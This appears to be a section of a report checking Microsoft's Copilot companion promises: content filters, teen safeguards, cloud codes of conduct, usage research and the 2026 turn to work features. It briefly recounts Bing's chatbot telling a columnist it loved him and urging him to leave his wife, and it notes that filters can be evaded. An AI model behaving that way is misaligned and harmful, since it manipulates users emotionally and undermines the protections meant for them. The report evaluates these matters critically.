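Microsoft describes several layers of protection in its transparency note. Before the model sees a request, Copilot runs it through classifiers, models trained to flag harmful or inappropriate material. Microsoft's standing instructions then guide the answer, and more classifiers check it. Microsoft also employs testers who try to provoke bad responses, and reruns automated tests when the product changes.

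Microsoft lists "sexually charged content that evades sexual-related content filters" among Copilot's known limitations. This is a normal admission for a chatbot and doesn't break the promise, but it is hard to interpret without failure rates. The description would fit a filter that misses one explicit request in ten thousand or one in twenty.

Microsoft's own history shows that written rules are not enough. In February 2023, Bing's chatbot told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. A ban on users creating adult content would not have prevented this, because the chatbot brought up the romance and nothing it wrote needed to be explicit. Microsoft has since replaced the models and safeguards, so the episode is poor evidence about Copilot today, but it does show that a test for romance has to cover what a chatbot says unprompted in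 a long conversation, as well as what it refuses.

More recently, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that the promised guardrails in ChatGPT for Teens were not working as described. OpenAI had built that version for minors and had announced its rules on romance only two months earlier. This result can't be applied to Copilot, which has different instructions and filters and uses models from several developers, but it is a good reason not to treat Microsoft's description of its safeguards as proof that they work.

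A proper test of Copilot would use accounts registered to a 13-year-old, a 16-year-old and an adult. Testers would make the same requests many times from each account, starting with mild flirting, then a steady romantic role and an explicit story. They would then repeat the requests after a long, friendly conversation and count the refusals. If Suleyman's claim holds, the adult account should face the same limits as the other two.

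The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and their effects on children in September 2025. It sought information from companies including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, but not from Microsoft. This is at most faint evidence in Microsoft's favour, because the FTC was gathering information and had not accused the listed companies of breaking the law. Microsoft was by then marketing Copilot as a companion to users as young as 13, and the FTC could reasonably have included it.

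### The models Microsoft sells to others

At the Paley summit, Suleyman spoke about services that Microsoft itself would provide. Microsoft also rents out AI models, including OpenAI's and xAI's, to businesses that build their own products on its cloud. If those customers could use the models to make erotic companions, Microsoft would earn money from something Suleyman called dangerous.

The April 2025 version of Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* forbids customers to create chatbots that are "erotic, romantic, or used for erotic or romantic purposes". It also prohibits sexually explicit content, which it defines broadly enough to include merely suggestive material. The only exception is for customers who need such content to test or improve safety systems. The code is stricter and clearer than the terms for Copilot's own users because it explicitly covers romance. It predates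 Suleyman's public statements by six months.

The code covered OpenAI's models by name, but it was less clear at first how far it applied to others. SAMexpert (2026), a software licensing consultancy, reports that from June 2026 Microsoft applied the code to every model deployed through Foundry, the part of its cloud where customers choose and run AI models. It also notes that the July terms explicitly included models from other companies. A business that rents Grok from Microsoft therefore may not turn it into a romantic companion, though the code doesn't restrict xAI when it sells companions directly to the public. Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly Microsoft enforces the code.

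A 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* is more awkward for the company, because it also barred customers from building chatbots for "companionship purposes", the same kind of restriction it placed on romance. By April 2025, after Microsoft had begun to sell Copilot as an AI companion, that wording was gone. Microsoft may have removed it for reasons unrelated to Copilot, such as the difficulty of defining companionship when it merged several codes into one.

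Microsoft's investment in OpenAI also weakens the contrast that Suleyman drew when he said "Other companies will build that", because Microsoft partly owns one of those companies. Rogelberg puts Microsoft's support at $13 billion in money and computing power since 2019. If an adult mode had made ChatGPT more profitable, Microsoft would have benefited as an investor, and its data centres might have run some of the conversations. But an investor doesn't control every product decision, the two companies were already becoming less closely tied, and Suleyman's promise covered only what Microsoft itself would build. OpenAI has since shelved the mode, so Microsoft has had no revenue from it.

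The verdict on erotica and simulated romance is "kept". Microsoft has not sold a mode for either, its rules prohibit sexual content for adults as well as minors, and it imposes an even broader ban on its cloud customers. The evidence is weaker for romance than for erotica, because Copilot's terms don't address romance and the verdict relies heavily on Suleyman's account of how Copilot responds to flirting.

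## Checking what lasted: use of Copilot and the changes of 2026

Microsoft's promises about companionship matter less if few people used Copilot as a companion, or if Microsoft soon dropped the features it had built for them. People did bring personal questions to Copilot in 2025, especially on their phones. But during 2026 Microsoft turned the product towards office work, ended Groups and moved Mico out of voice mode.

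### What people asked Copilot in 2025

The most detailed evidence comes from Microsoft. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations from 7 January to 25 September 2025. All 12 authors, including Suleyman, worked at Microsoft AI. They randomly sampled about 144,000 conversations a day, excluding people signed in with business or school accounts. Software removed personal details, and no researcher read the conversations. Classifiers labelled each one with a topic, such as "Relationships", and an intent, such as "Searching" or "Advice".

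The researchers ranked the topics but did not publish each one's share of conversations. Technology came first overall, work and career second, and health and fitness third. On phones, health came first in every month and at every hour of the day. The most common intent was searching for information, followed by seeking advice. Personal use was common, but outsiders cannot tell whether health made up a tenth of phone conversations or a third.

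The topics people raised varied with the time of day and the calendar. On desktop computers, work and career overtook technology between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Religion and philosophy moved up the ranking late at night and stayed higher until dawn. In February, personal growth and wellness rose in the days before Valentine's Day, and relationships spiked on the day itself. Because these are rankings, philosophy could have climbed at night just because people stopped asking about work, even if they asked no more philosophical questions than at noon.

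The labels are also broad. "Advice" covers feedback, brainstorming and emotional support, so a request for comments on a cover letter gets the same label as a request for comfort after a break-up. The most common pairing on phones was health with searching, which would include looking up a drug's side effects. Some people surely used Copilot "as a confidant for personal topics", as Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest, but people also look up health questions on search engines without confiding in them.

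None of this shows whether users were better off. The researchers sampled conversations and did not track users or measure what happened afterwards. Someone who asks about chest pain at 2 a.m. might go to hospital sooner because of the answer, or might feel reassured and go back to sleep when they shouldn't, and the conversation would get the same labels in either case. A question about a partner on Valentine's Day might lead to a good talk with that partner or replace one.

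The sample also ended four weeks before the Fall Release, so it contains no evidence about Mico, Groups or Real Talk. Based on the sample, Costa-Gomes and colleagues proposed that a desktop assistant should concentrate on information and getting work done, while a mobile one "might prioritize empathy, brevity, and personal guidance". This gave Microsoft an argument for keeping a companion on phones, but eight months later the company began moving everyone to a single app centred on work.

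### How Copilot turned towards work

On 17 March 2026 Microsoft combined its consumer and business Copilot teams under Andreou, its head of product and growth. In two memos to staff, published as *Announcing Copilot leadership update* (Nadella and Suleyman, 2026), Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that Andreou would report directly to him, and Suleyman wrote that he would now "focus all my energy on our Superintelligence efforts", which meant building AI models. Suleyman no longer ran the product that his promises described, but he kept a secondary reporting line from Andreou and a seat on the Copilot leadership team, and said he would continue to support product strategy.

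Andreou, who scaled back the companion, had helped to launch it. He had presented Mico and Groups to the public himself, and had argued against flattering users or trying to hold their attention. That makes it hard to see the change as a growth executive pushing out a humanist.

In a July memo to staff, Andreou wrote that his team had "stripped out what wasn't working" and that Copilot should focus on "real work", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race*, which relies on reporting by The Information. The article gives Podcasts and Copilot Labs, a programme for trying early features, as examples of what he removed, but doesn't mention Mico or Groups.

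Microsoft began merging the consumer app with the Microsoft 365 Copilot app in the week of 13 August. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* that consumers would feel most of the changes. Starting on 18 August, Microsoft retired Groups (called Group Chat on its support pages), Podcasts, Copilot Labs and the consumer version of Deep Research, a tool for writing detailed reports. People could still chat for free with a personal account, and Microsoft kept personal and work data separate in the new app. The Windows and Mac versions were due in mid-September, according to Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One*.

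The same update removed Mico from voice mode. Users could still talk to Copilot, but without the avatar. Mico now appears as an animated tutor in Learn Live, Copilot's voice-based tutoring feature. Any colours and looks users had chosen for it did not carry over.

On 25 September, Rubino (2026) called the change to Copilot a "strategic reset" in *The AI built for work*, an article for Windows Central. In November Microsoft promoted Copilot as "intelligence built for work", with new features called Home, Autopilot, Workspaces and Code. A year earlier it had introduced Mico as "your AI companion".

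### What became of group chats, Real Talk and memory

Microsoft gave two incompatible accounts of what would happen to old group chats. On its support page about the merger, Microsoft told users that each group chat would remain in their history as a one-to-one conversation with Copilot, but that they would lose access to other participants' prompts and images. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, however, states that group threads, messages and images "will not carry forward". The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it* and other press reports also said the threads would be lost.

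It is unclear which account proved right, but under either, users lost what the other people in the group had written. If six friends had planned a holiday together, each would at best keep their own messages and Copilot's replies.

The contradiction also matters for Microsoft's promise of user control. Someone who read only the merger page had little reason to copy their messages before the update, and may have lost them. That was careless of Microsoft, given that promise, but the "kept" verdict on memory controls still stands because it concerned what Copilot stores about a user and whether the user can delete it.

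Neither support page mentions Real Talk or memory. Their absence from the lists of retired features is only weak evidence that they survived, because Microsoft also wrote that unnamed "other features" were retiring and that some might be temporarily unavailable. The evidence for memory is slightly better, because the merger page directs users to privacy information about "personalization", which suggests that Copilot still adapts to individuals in some way. But Microsoft's list of the data it would transfer covers chats, images and other content made with Copilot, and doesn't mention saved memories.

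We cannot tell whether Real Talk survived. Memory probably did in some form, but we don't know whether Copilot kept what users had asked it to remember before the merger.

### Why Microsoft changed course

Weak consumer demand is the most obvious explanation. The Next Web reports that the consumer app has about 38.5 million monthly users, an estimate it attributes to Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. The Next Web does not give the month or say whether the figure includes people who used Copilot's website. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) found that ChatGPT's app reached one billion monthly users in May 2026, about 26 times as many. Google's Gemini had also reached about a billion by August, and Office Watch reports around 250 million for Anthropic's Claude.

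Microsoft's own numbers looked better, partly because they covered more products. In November 2025 it counted 150 million monthly users across all its Copilots, including business customers, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Influencers Try to Make Copilot as Cool as ChatGPT* (2025). Windows Latest (2026) reported in February that active users of Microsoft 365 Copilot had increased tenfold and that average conversations per user had doubled in a year. But people can also use that app to manage Office files, so some of them may not have opened it for the AI. Neither figure shows how many people used the consumer app.

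Apptopia, another app analytics company, estimates that the consumer app's daily US users fell 84%, from 1.1 million in March 2026 to 181,000 in July. Removing Mico can't have caused this, because Microsoft removed it afterwards. The decline started in the same month as the reorganisation, so Microsoft may have contributed to it by shifting its attention elsewhere, but we can't tell from the figures why people left.

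Mico probably wasn't the original problem either. Three months before the Fall Release, the Copilot phone app had been downloaded 79 million times, compared with 900 million for ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Microsoft's Copilot is getting lapped by 900 million ChatGPT downloads* (2025). Copilot was already far behind when Mico and Groups arrived, and they did not close the gap. Microsoft has published no usage figures for either feature, so the people who tried them may have liked them.

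Meanwhile, the business product was growing. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) reports more than 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot in July, up from 20 million in April by Office Watch's count. That was still only about 7% of the more than 450 million paid seats for Microsoft's office software. Business customers also used Copilot differently from consumers. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of the chat feature in Microsoft 365 Copilot, estimates that 82% to 89% of its use was for work and about 10% was personal.

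Microsoft's turn to business customers best explains which features it cut. Consumers also lost Podcasts and Deep Research, which had little to do with companionship. The Next Web reports that paying professional users got a tool called Researcher in place of Deep Research. Microsoft would not have needed to take a research tool away from consumers just to make Copilot less like a companion.

A change of mind about giving AI a face is a weaker explanation. It would fit Suleyman's increasingly strict statements in 2026 about AI that claims to have feelings, but he is not known to have connected them to Mico's removal. Microsoft also kept the face for tutoring, saying that "Learn is where the character has the most room to grow". Copilot accepts users aged 13 and over, so some of the students using Mico may well be teenagers. A company worried about people becoming attached to an expressive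 character would be unlikely to keep it for tutoring.

Microsoft said on its support page that it had learned from Mico about warmth, expressiveness and how people like to talk to AI, but it didn't say what it had learned. It may have found that most people didn't want a face, or that they liked one only in certain settings. The Next Web read Microsoft's separate remark about "room to grow" as a way to avoid admitting that Mico had not worked. GeekWire described Mico as part of Suleyman's bet that warmth and personality would win users from ChatGPT, and concluded that the bet had failed.

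Weak consumer demand and the appeal of business customers probably both shaped the merged app. Microsoft's consumer app was small and losing US users while its business product was gaining paying users, and the company built the merged app around the business product.

### What the withdrawal says about the promises

The end of Groups matters most for the promise to strengthen ties between people. Groups was the only Fall Release feature that clearly put several people in the same conversation, and it lasted about ten months. Microsoft said it was retiring the feature to focus on "streamlined, high-quality interactions" and would apply what it had learned to other parts of Copilot. It did not offer consumers a replacement for group chat.

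Still, Microsoft promised stronger human ties, and group chat was only one possible way to build them. No known study shows whether Groups brought people closer, or tests Suleyman's claim that private conversations with Copilot help users' other relationships. It is therefore unclear whether Microsoft kept this promise, although it can now point to less in the product as evidence that it did.

The promise not to pose as a person now looks slightly better kept. Mico's emotional expressions, the main reason for the "partly kept" verdict, are gone from ordinary voice conversations, though they may continue in Learn Live, where Microsoft still gives Mico real-time animation. The change brings Copilot closer to Suleyman's rule whatever Microsoft's motive was, because this check is about how the product behaves. But the ten months in which Microsoft offered the face in voice mode still count.

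On engagement, Andreou wrote in his July memo that Copilot should be "optimized for outcomes". This resembles Suleyman's earlier claim that his team measured successful sessions instead of screen time. Selling seats to employers may also weaken the incentive to keep people chatting, since employers pay for useful work, not long conversations. But employers are less likely to renew software their staff ignore, so Microsoft still has a reason to encourage frequent use. The verdict on this promise remains "cannot be told" without access to Microsoft's internal targets.

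Dropping a feature because it doesn't pay says something about demand, but it neither confirms nor refutes the principle behind the feature. Mico's removal doesn't show that a friendly face harms people, and the end of Groups doesn't show that AI cannot bring friends together. Suleyman's principles describe how a companion should behave if a company builds one, and they don't oblige Microsoft to keep building one at a loss.

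Ending Groups is limited evidence about Microsoft's priorities. When the company simplified Copilot, it gave up its clearest attempt at making the product social, even though that attempt served one of its oldest promises. This would count seriously against Microsoft's commitment if it had evidence that Groups was strengthening friendships, but if hardly anyone used the feature, users lost very little.
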